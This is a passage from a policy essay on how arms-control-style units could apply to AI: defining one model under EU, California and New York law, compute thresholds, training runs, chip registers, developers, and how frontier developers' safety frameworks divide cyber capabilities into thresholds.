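Government archives could help separate these explanations. Records of the 1996 meeting, or of the American decisions to oppose the Russian resolutions, might show whether officials tried to define a unit and failed, or rejected a limit before considering how to count. Vaynman and Volpe's data cannot distinguish between the explanations, because cyber weapons are rated the same way for all 51 years. But for missiles, Vaynman and Volpe could compare talks before and after the technology changed.

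A sudden rise in governments' interest would be another test of whether lack of interest is the main obstacle to agreement. Burgers and Robinson observe that cyber weapons have caused no public trauma comparable to the use of gas in the First World War. One expert in the study by Reinhold and colleagues thought that a cyberattack with massive effects on civilians could change attitudes. If governments then quickly agreed on a crude counting rule, the main obstacle would have been a lack of interest. If they negotiated seriously but got stuck on whether a modified payload was a new weapon, the lack of a unit would have become a cause of failure in its own right.

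## What counts as one AI model

Governments have put off defining one cyber weapon, but the European Union, California and New York have already had to work on what counts as one AI model, because their laws attach duties to each model. None of these laws caps the number of models a company may have, but a company that updates its chatbot needs to know whether it now has a second model, which would bring separate duties for the company.

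### Five possible units

The models these laws cover are mostly neural networks. Such a model consists of numbers called weights or parameters, often many billions of them, and a specification of how to calculate with them. Developers set the weights by training. Pre-training, the large first stage, gives the model its general abilities, usually by having it predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Developers then adjust the weights further, for instance to make the model follow instructions or write better code, using methods such as fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

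A hypothetical company completes one pre-training run. It fine-tunes the result in spring and again in autumn, and sells the two versions under different names. For each version it also makes a smaller file with rounded weights, which is cheaper to run. It builds the versions into a chatbot and a coding tool, and at busy times 20,000 copies run at once.

| Unit | How many the company has |
|---|---|
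| Pre-training run | 1 |
| Named release | 2 |
| Deployed system | 2 |
| Weights file | 4 |
| Running copy | 20,000 |

Weights files have the same weakness as malware files, because rounding the weights (quantisation) changes the file's hash but leaves the model's behaviour much the same. Running copies of a model resemble installed copies of malware, except that the company running them knows and chooses how many there are. More copies do more work in the same time, but they all have the same abilities.

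### Where the model ends and the system begins

The boundary between a model and the product around it is vague. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They found 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms but 43 of an AI model, with some double counting. Most official definitions go back to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Its 2024 memorandum describes a model variously as a component of a system, a representation of something in the world, and a function that turns inputs into outputs.

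For current AI, Sun and colleagues define a model as the trained parameters and their architecture, meaning the specification needed to calculate with them. A system is one or more models plus an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. Something therefore belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. Here is how the test sorts the parts of a typical chatbot:

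- The standing instructions that the company gives the chatbot are text, so they are outside the model.
- A database in which the chatbot looks things up is outside the model too, as is the setting that controls how random its answers are.
- A filter that blocks dangerous questions may be part of a model if its makers trained it, but not if they wrote its rules by hand.
- An adapter, a small set of extra weights that somebody trains and attaches to a finished model, is part of the model.

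Sun and colleagues also offer a counting rule. Trained parts are one model if they produce an output together and nobody can use them separately to produce it. Under this rule, a mixture of experts, which is a network that sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks, counts as one model.

The rule works less well for adapters. Suppose a company keeps one base model unchanged and trains a thousand adapters for it, one for each customer. No adapter works without the base model, which works with any of them, so the company could defend a count of one or a thousand. Counting weapons is similarly difficult when a military service can combine one payload with ten propagation methods. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions do not settle how large a modification must be to create a new model.

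Their distinction matters more for deciding who is responsible. They describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because parts of the application outside the model had elicited the material. Counting models could not distinguish such an application from a harmless one built on the same model.

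AI companies use the word "model" loosely. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but a "system card" for GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind still called its Gemini 3 Pro document a model card, although the document also covered safety filters in the product. Sun and colleagues advise regulators who want to cover the whole system to say so explicitly instead of stretching the meaning of "model".

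### One model for its maker, two for a stranger

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models", and more duties if a model poses "systemic risk". A provider is roughly anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission intends to apply these terms.

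The Commission concedes that some common techniques make it "difficult to clearly delineate a model and its lifecycle". It names quantisation, distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and merging (combining the weights of several models, for example by averaging them). Its convention is that a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, and that everything the provider does to the model afterwards, even after release, is further development of the same model. The invented company therefore has one model, whatever it calls the spring and autumn versions. It has to keep one set of technical documents up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, keep assessing that risk.

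The Commission applies a different rule when an outside company modifies the model. It treats that company as the provider of a modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications, used to train a model.

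Suppose the original model has 500 billion parameters and its developers trained it on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For many language models, the Commission accepts six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens as an approximation of training compute. Here that is 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a third of that is 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Who fine-tunes the model | Compute for the fine-tuning | Resulting number of models |
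|---|---|---|
| The original provider | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 |
| An outside company | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 |
| An outside company that knows the original's compute | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 |
| An outside company that cannot know or estimate it | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 |

The original provider and the outside company could fine-tune the model on the same data and end up with identical weights, but only the outside company would have created a second model. The last row uses a fallback limit of a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which applies when the original is a model with systemic risk and the outside company cannot find out or estimate the original's compute. Whether the same fine-tuning creates a new model can therefore depend on what the company knows.

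These results look odd because the Commission's aim is to assign responsibility, not to count models. It reasons that the original provider cannot foresee how such a large modification by someone else will change the risks, so the modifier should assess them. The modifier has to document only the changes and the new training data, not the entire model. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also assess and reduce that risk.

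The convention would be easy to exploit if a treaty used it to count models. A state allowed ten models could have one laboratory do all the later training on each and replace almost all of their abilities without declaring an eleventh. New START also let a missile keep its identity when its owner changed the number of warheads on it, but inspectors counted the warheads separately.

The rule also leaves some cases open. The Commission accepts estimates of compute that are accurate to within 30 percent. The original's true figure could therefore be 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of which is 1.3 × 10²⁵, and the outside company's fine-tuning would then fall below the limit. The criterion refers to the compute for "the modification", so it is unclear whether several small modifications by one company add up. A merged model is even harder to classify because it may come from two pre-training runs. The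 Commission wants the provider to add the compute of both when checking for systemic risk, but its lifecycle rule does not specify whether the result continues one of the old models or is a new model.

Such disputes should be rare for now. The European Commission says in its published answers to common questions that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, and it has said it will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines.

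### The thresholds compared

Whether a model qualifies for regulation also depends partly on compute, and the thresholds in the EU and the American states differ by a factor of ten. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the New York and California laws. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of earlier definitions, covers California's vetoed bill SB 1047.

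| Law | Status | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Duties apply since August 2025 | As a guide, more than 10²³ FLOP and able to generate language, or images or video from text |
| EU, systemic risk | Duties apply since August 2025 | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| California (SB 53) | In effect since January 2026 | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Above 10²⁶ operations |
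| California (SB 1047) | Vetoed in 2024 | Above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or fine-tuned from such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million |

The model in the worked example, at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe but is not a "frontier model" in California or New York, where the 10²⁶ figure is part of the definition. The European threshold is less rigid, because a provider can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

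Both states count the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" toward the frontier-model threshold. A model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to pre-train becomes a frontier model once its developer uses another 3 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it. Cooley advises companies that modify other people's frontier models to check whether the laws apply to them too. The state definition, unlike the Commission's indicator, sets no minimum size for a modification.

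The states come closer to counting releases in their reporting rules, which require a developer to publish a report before it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The requirement applies whether or not the modified version counts as a new model, but somebody still has to decide what "substantially" means. Sun and colleagues raise the same problem with scholars who sort modifications into substantial and insubstantial ones.

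SB 1047 would have counted a modified model as a new one once the modification used a fixed amount of compute, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission sets the limit at a third of the compute used to train the original model. The two limits are close for an original trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, but for one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, the Commission's limit is 3.3 × 10²⁶, about eleven times as high. The Commission prefers a relative limit because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute. That is a good reason if the aim is to treat modifiers equally, but it is less convincing if the concern is danger, since a modest amount of further training can change what a very capable model will do.

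The state laws also base some duties on the developer's size. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the heaviest duties fall on companies that have trained or begun training a frontier model and have annual revenues above $500 million. New York originally identified large developers by their spending on compute, then adopted the same revenue test.

### Small models with large teachers

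The Institute for Law & AI describes compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are a proxy for its risks. Compute is a practical measure because developers can estimate it before training begins and others can check it, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists. The proxy is weakest when a model gets much of its ability from something other than its own training.

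Distillation is one way this happens. A small "student" model learns from the answers of a large "teacher" model, which can be far cheaper than learning the same things from raw data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Its developers reported direct costs of less than $6 million, a figure that excluded the cost of its teacher. Casper and colleagues want developers to count everything they spend on a project, including the cost of training teacher models.

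The Commission, by contrast, leaves out the compute that trained the teacher but includes the compute the teacher used to generate training examples that are not public. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a teacher and 5 × 10²⁴ on a student. The student is below the European threshold for systemic risk under the Commission's method. Under the method of Casper and colleagues, the total is 2.05 × 10²⁶, which is above every threshold in the table. If the company had instead used a teacher that somebody else had released freely, Casper and colleagues would leave the teacher out, partly because its ability is already available to everyone, so their result also depends on who did the training.

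New York's original law covered any model distilled from a frontier model. Amendments in March 2026 removed that clause, so a capable distilled model with little training of its own now falls outside the definition.

### Ability that depends on the question's budget

A model's ability also depends on how much computing it does when it answers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before replying, and it did better on many tasks when it had more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

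Any unit based on weights has a problem, because the same file could fail a hard task with little computing power and complete it with a lot. A regulator who wanted to classify the file by what it can do would have to specify how much computing power it may use, and a user with more money could then run it with more than the regulator had tested.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also list questions that a definition of training compute has to answer. One is whether to count the work repeated when developers restart a failed run from a saved copy, as they often do. Another is whether to count the compute used to generate artificial training data. Future models may also keep learning after release, in which case training and use would no longer be separate. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that these questions have answers, but they expect jurisdictions to answer them differently.

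The Commission published some answers eleven days later. A provider that generates a hundred unpublished artificial examples must count the compute for all of them, even if it keeps only ten, but it need not count the compute for a failed experiment whose results it discards. These conventions are like counting a bomber as one warhead, and they seem workable. The disagreement over teachers suggests that Ball and Ramakrishnan were right about the second point, and different rules for Europe and America would recreate the trouble with the Moscow Treaty.

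Legislators know that their proxy will become outdated. *California SB 53* (2025) requires an annual review of its definition of a frontier model, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The law also includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future. Legislators could instead use capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, but dangerous abilities are no easier to count than models.

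### Counting by product name

In practice, officials can also identify models by name. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the episode. As with an export licence, officials had to identify particular items at a particular time, which they could do without a theory of what counts as one model.

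A model's name would be much less useful in a lasting limit, because the developer chooses it. If an order restricted a model by name and the developer released a lightly fine-tuned version under a new name, officials would have to decide whether the order covered that version too.

The number of model names is a poor guide to the number of models. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, OpenAI's o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out. Under the Commission's rule, the two count as one model if both come from a single pre-training run, and as two if each had its own. Test scores cannot show which is the case, because a new pre-training run or further work on an old one could produce the same result.

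Counting names also misses models that a company uses but does not sell. Both state laws cover some of these by requiring large developers to send regulators regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally. A treaty would have even more reason to cover them, because a government laboratory might never publicly name its best model.

### The declared training run

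An international agreement could avoid many of these problems by regulating how models are made instead of the finished models. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and undeclared or unmonitored runs of that size would be banned. A joint body would compare chip-use records with chip inventories and could ask for access if something looked wrong.

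This would warn each side of the other's progress without limiting it. Daley considers an agreement to give warning weaker than a cap on capabilities, but describes this version as deliberately demanding and assumes that both governments want it. A country that expected a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to tell its rival about its progress.

The training run is attractive as a unit because a large one is, in Daley's view, "a reasonably visible industrial event". It needs far more chips, electricity and coordination than writing an exploit does, and it produces evidence before the model is finished. The Commission's guidelines calculate a run's compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The guidelines put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second.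 At half that speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would keep about 26,000 such chips busy for 90 days.

Negotiators would still need to define one run. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, a country could train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, stop, and later start another run of the same size from the saved weights. Neither run would cross the threshold, though the model's training would total 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Adding up all the training behind a set of weights, as the EU and the states do, would address this, but inspectors would then have to establish which weights a run started from, and those weights are among a developer's most closely guarded secrets.

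A state could also split a training run across several sites. Ten sites with 2,600 chips each could together perform the same 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, if the developers could coordinate them well enough, but each site would perform only 10²⁵. Daley calls this a problem of accounting and attribution, which is different from the problem of finding a secret data centre.

More efficient training methods also weaken the unit. If researchers halved the compute needed for a given ability, a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would produce what the parties had expected from 10²⁶, without anyone breaking the agreement. Daley regards training compute as a usable warning indicator in the near term, but not a permanent one, because models can gain ability by reasoning at length without a new training run.

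Because the same data centre may serve customers, researchers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, monitoring records that prove compliance could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing. Daley expects a cycle in which fear of spying leads governments to restrict access, the resulting uncertainty leads domestic opponents to demand stricter proof, and stricter proof requires more access. How much doubt a government tolerates is a political choice. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, but neither government calculated its number from how many earthquakes might be mistaken for tests.

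### Counting chips

A treaty could also track the chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares specialised AI chips with nuclear material. Nearly all states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors check these declarations. Baker suggests a similar system for advanced chips, with built-in mechanisms that could help inspectors verify how owners had used them.

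Chips avoid the problems that make cyber weapons hard to count. Nobody can copy a chip for free, merge two into one or change one by editing a file. Each can carry a serial number, and an inspector can count chips before their owner uses them to train a model. Chips differ in speed, but a treaty could cap their combined computing power, much as START I capped the combined throw-weight of missiles.

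Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties of verification would be no worse than those that governments managed in nuclear arms control. This preparation includes developing secure ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' secrets, and starting with a limited system that governments could quickly strengthen. By rough calculation, the direct costs of inspection would be similar to or lower than those of nuclear inspections. These estimates apply to large-scale AI development in data centres and assume that ordinary consumer chips could not be used to get around the rules.

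According to Baker, the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures, but an earlier one focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. A chip register would have the same weakness if a state could buy or make chips without recording them.

The larger difficulty is that a chip has many uses. The same one can train a dangerous model, answer schoolchildren's questions or simulate a new drug. Counting every look-alike, as START I did, would restrict a large part of the economy to limit a small part of what the chips do. It is therefore easier to imagine a treaty under which inspectors keep track of chips, to work out whether a large undeclared training run was possible, than one that limits how many chips a country can have.

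### Counting developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the companies at the frontier than their models. In their sample wording for an American law, a "covered frontier developer" is a company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to this year. They think perhaps five to ten American firms work at the frontier. The list of such firms changes more slowly than the list of models, and a rule for firms can also cover matters not specific to one model, such as theft by employees. Casper and colleagues likewise suggest that regulators might target developers or "model families", because two versions of one base model can be nearly identical.

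A company might split itself up to stay below the spending limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to look through such arrangements, and that the attempt would be obvious among so few firms. They give more weight to the objection that dangerous abilities could spread to many smaller developers, and admit that their approach would not be enough if that happened.

The proposal is for domestic law, under which a company has a reason to split, and it does not transfer well to a cap between states. A state allowed only a certain number of developers would have a reason to merge them. It could put all its researchers in one national laboratory, count as having a single developer, and train as many models as its chips allowed. An agreement could still require developers to file declarations, since someone has to be accountable for each training run.

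### A physical unit, up to a point

The ratings below are based on the five tests for a unit of count and on the assumption that the parties want a numerical limit. No current AI law imposes one.

| Unit | Boundary | Persistence | Distinguishable | Identification before use | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights file | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Large training run | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Partly |
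| Named release | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | No | No |
| Deployed system | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Running copy | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Advanced chip | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
| Developer | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | No |

Chips are a better unit for arms control than any of the candidates for one cyber weapon, and large training runs are a fairly good one because they depend on chips. Both do well because they are physical. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification relies on measurements that experts can check independently. Inspectors could distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked alike by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable measurement of the harm an AI system might do. Chips and electricity can be measured,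 but they are only inputs to a model.

The advantage also shrinks once training ends. A state can copy the finished weights for nothing and keep them on ordinary disks, and a model trained before the treaty took effect would not appear in any later record of runs. Daley notes that detecting a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning". Running the model still takes chips, and heavy use takes a great many, so an inventory of chips would still limit how many copies a state could run. But it would not reveal which model the state was running, and a few copies of a dangerous one might need so few chips that no inspector would notice.

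## What counts as one dangerous AI capability

Governments worry about what finished AI models can do, which limits on chips, training runs or the number of models address only indirectly. Some rules therefore limit abilities directly. These rules treat a small distilled model that can break into power stations the same as a huge one that can, however its developers trained it. A limit on one ability can also leave a model's harmless uses unrestricted. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it blocked the creation of exploits but allowed defensive work such as reviewing code for security flaws, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

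But a capability is harder to single out than a model, because it is a fact about what the model would do if given a certain task, rather than a weights file with a beginning and an end. A capability also need not have a separate origin. Digital Watch Observatory's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* explains that Anthropic did not specifically train Mythos Preview to attack software. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

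A description of an ability can also be as broad or as narrow as its writer likes. "Hacking", "finding flaws in browsers" and "finding memory errors in Firefox" could all describe the same work. Developers have redrawn these boundaries several times. In April 2025, without any change in its models' abilities, OpenAI split a category called "Model Autonomy" into three: improving AI, acting for long periods without human direction, and surviving and replicating independently. Anthropic divided its threshold for AI research into two levels in March 2025, and by 2026 it had one again. When it made the division, it remarked that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

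### How three developers divide cyber ability

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies for managing severe risks from their most advanced models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had found that every policy it studied in 2024 used capability thresholds. The companies have not agreed on which categories of capability the thresholds should cover.

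OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a single cybersecurity category, covering both attack and defence, with two thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also has one cyber category, but with a single threshold. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, has three cyber tiers. In the table, a "zero-day" exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and "uplift" is the extra help that an attacker gets from the model.

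| Policy | Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety policy | High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" OR the "discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
| OpenAI, safety policy | Critical | With tools but no human help, find and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" OR devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets, given only a general goal |
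| OpenAI, legal document | Tier 1 | Give help equivalent to public resources, or material help with attacks that use known methods |
| OpenAI, legal document | Tiers 2 and 3 | Nearly the same as High and Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Provide "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

The safety policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't name a particular cyber test or a passing score. OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability level defined in the policy. A group of senior staff then considers the scores along with other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" and sets an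 "alert threshold" slightly below the capability level in its own policy, in case a model reaches that level before the next full assessment.

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds, none of them for cyber. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one sabotage by AI systems, and one automated research. Anthropic says it covers cyber offence in a separate document for California's SB 53, which uses a tiered system. Its proposal for government regulation lists large-scale discovery of software flaws as one of four catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. For the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic divides cyber uses into four classes, from prohibited to benign.

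| Anthropic's document | How it divides cyber |
|---|---|
| Voluntary safety policy | No cyber threshold |
| Compliance document for California | One risk category with several tiers |
| Proposal to governments | One catastrophic risk |
| Filters for Fable 5 | Four classes of use |

These divisions need not contradict each other, because the documents have different purposes. A filter has to decide whether to block each request, so it needs finer categories than a policy on catastrophes. But the divisions show that even one company has no standard list of cyber capabilities for its own models. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, says that all the Forum's member firms identify advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but acknowledges that setting and evaluating thresholds for them can be challenging.

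### A line that moves with the field

The EU's AI Act instead classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk mainly if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that exceeds the compute threshold is only presumed to have them. The definition does not list the capabilities or separate one from another.

Because the comparison is with the best models available, the threshold rises as the field advances. Suppose a model is the world's best at writing exploits in 2026 and twenty others have overtaken it by 2029. Its exploits may work as well as ever, but its abilities might no longer be "high-impact". This makes sense for a law meant to follow the strongest current models, but under a treaty with a numerical cap, a state could get back under the cap by waiting for its rivals to make progress.

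Developers compare capabilities with different baselines. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it enables severe harm that people could not already cause with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with what would happen without generative AI. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 use a moving baseline. They treat finding a flaw as "low-risk" if other widely available models could easily find it, and "high-risk" otherwise.

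Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If somebody had tricked a model into finding it that month, when no other tool could, Anthropic would have rated the incident as severe. Today it would give the same incident the lowest rating, even though the model would be doing exactly the same thing. Anthropic explains that "the level changes because the baseline moved", since every scanner now detects the flaw.

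### One model, three steps

Suppose a developer tests a new model on a copy of the waterworks' network, which is reasonably well defended. The model finds the flaw in the remote-login software, writes an exploit for it, and reaches the computer that controls the pumps, all without human help. AI developers use different categories, so they would divide this performance differently.

| Scheme | How it would treat the three steps |
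|---|---|
| OpenAI's High threshold | One threshold, which the model reaches in two ways |
| OpenAI's legal description of cyber offence | Three of the four examples it lists: finding flaws, generating exploits and using them in operations (the fourth is scaling up attacks) |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | One level if the added harm would be severe, otherwise none |
| Anthropic's voluntary policy | No cyber threshold to reach |
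| Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 | At least three separate entries, in one or two classes |

The best argument for counting three capabilities is that a model can have one without the others. The best agent in *CyberBinGym*, for instance, found many more flaws than it could exploit, and someone with a stolen password can enter a network without an exploit. But the same argument would justify counting more than three, because a model might find flaws in one programming language and miss them in another, or write exploits for Linux and fail on Windows. If every skill that a model can have separately counts as one capability, the total depends on how finely a tester divides the skills.

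One could instead count all three skills as a single capability, since they came from the same general improvements and an attacker who wants to stop the pumps needs the whole sequence. OpenAI's High threshold partly reflects this, because it joins "discovery and exploitation" with an "and". Joining them seems sensible for attackers, who have little use for a flaw that nobody can exploit, but less so for defenders, who benefit from a model that finds flaws even if it cannot exploit them.

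Available tests separate the steps in different ways. ExploitGym starts from known flaws, so Astra's score of 42.4 percent measures its ability to write exploits, the middle step, but not its ability to find flaws. A developer who relied on this test would be treating exploit writing as one capability, even if its policy defined capabilities differently.

### With tools and a budget

To do any of this, the model in the example needed more than the ability to produce text. It needed a way to run programs, a connection to the test network and enough computing time for its failed attempts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) likewise describes Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". So one could say that the capability belongs to the model, its tools and its computing time together.

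A result from July 2026 shows how much the budget matters. HAWK, a candidate for an American standard, is a method for signing digital messages that was designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, working with a researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Prompts quoted by Willison (2026) show that the model needed repeated urging on these cryptographic attacks because it tended to treat the problems as impossible.

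Saying only that Mythos Preview can find weaknesses like the one in HAWK would be misleading, because it did so once, with a researcher's help and a budget that a government or a large company could easily afford but a lone hacker probably could not. Nobody has reported whether it could have done the same for $1,000. Confirming that an attack works may also take resources. Anthropic published a second attack at the same time, on a weakened version of the AES cipher, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that one of the results was correct.

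Whether a model seems to have an ability can depend on how many attempts the budget allows. Suppose a model succeeds in 3 percent of its attempts at an attack, the attempts are independent, and the attacker can easily tell when one has worked. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − 0.97ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 95% |

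A tester who can pay for one attempt would probably conclude that the model lacks the ability, even though an attacker who can pay for a hundred would almost certainly get the result. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Google DeepMind tries to give its models suitable tools and computing power during tests, so that it assesses the systems people are likely to build with those models.

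A full statement of a capability would therefore have to specify the task, the kind of target, the tools, the budget and the success rate. Changing any of these produces a different statement, which may or may not be true of the same model. This is manageable when deciding whether a model has passed one fixed threshold, but it makes a count of capabilities almost meaningless, because breaking into the waterworks for $500 and for $5,000 could be one capability or two.

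### A threshold is not a count

The 1990 European treaty used a weight threshold to help decide which vehicles counted as battle tanks, and a ceiling to limit the number of tanks. The developers' policies have only thresholds. A developer has to add safeguards when a model reaches one, but it can own any number of such models.

This seems to avoid most of the trouble with units. OpenAI joined the two abilities in each of its cyber thresholds with "OR", and it applied the Critical threshold to Astra the same way. A model that meets both conditions gets the same rating as a model that meets one, so nobody has to decide whether they are two capabilities or two aspects of one. Overlap between categories is therefore harmless here, as it is in export licensing.

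A threshold can also work when the evidence is incomplete. OpenAI had rated its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol as High. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical. It tightened security and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. When it released Astra on 3 September, it described the model as its first to reach Critical. A company can act on suspicion because it is setting rules for itself. But a treaty inspector who reported that a state had "between two and five" dangerous capabilities would not have established whether the state had exceeded a limit of four.

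Critics can reply that thresholds only move the dispute to the choice of test. Astra's results support this objection. It scored 42.4 percent on ExploitGym and 100 percent on ExploitBench, so people could have picked a score to show either that it was dangerous or that it still had a long way to go. A cryptography benchmark of 191 tasks offers a similar choice. The Hacker News reports that five models broke between 65 and 86 percent of the easier schemes, but only six to twelve of the full-strength ones.

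Scores also change quickly. In August 2025 GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players break into practice systems to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI responded by planning as if each new model could reach High. That was prudent, but it also suggests that the company did not trust scores as a way to determine when a model had reached that level.

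Some counting is still necessary. A benchmark score is a count of completed tasks, so the benchmark's designers have to decide what counts as one success. GPT-5.5, for example, scores 23 percent on ExploitGym if every break-in counts, but 13 percent if a break-in has to use the assigned flaw. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires exploits for "many" critical systems, so somebody has to judge how many are enough and whether two versions of Windows are one system or two. These problems are smaller than counting capabilities, because a rough answer will often do. A model that can break into fifty critical systems meets any reasonable definition of "many".

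The developers say that tests cannot settle the matter. OpenAI's legal document explains that some tests can help to show that a model has not reached a threshold, but passing them does not prove that the model has reached it. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because its most accurate ones changed so often. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out one of its thresholds for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) criticises Google DeepMind for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

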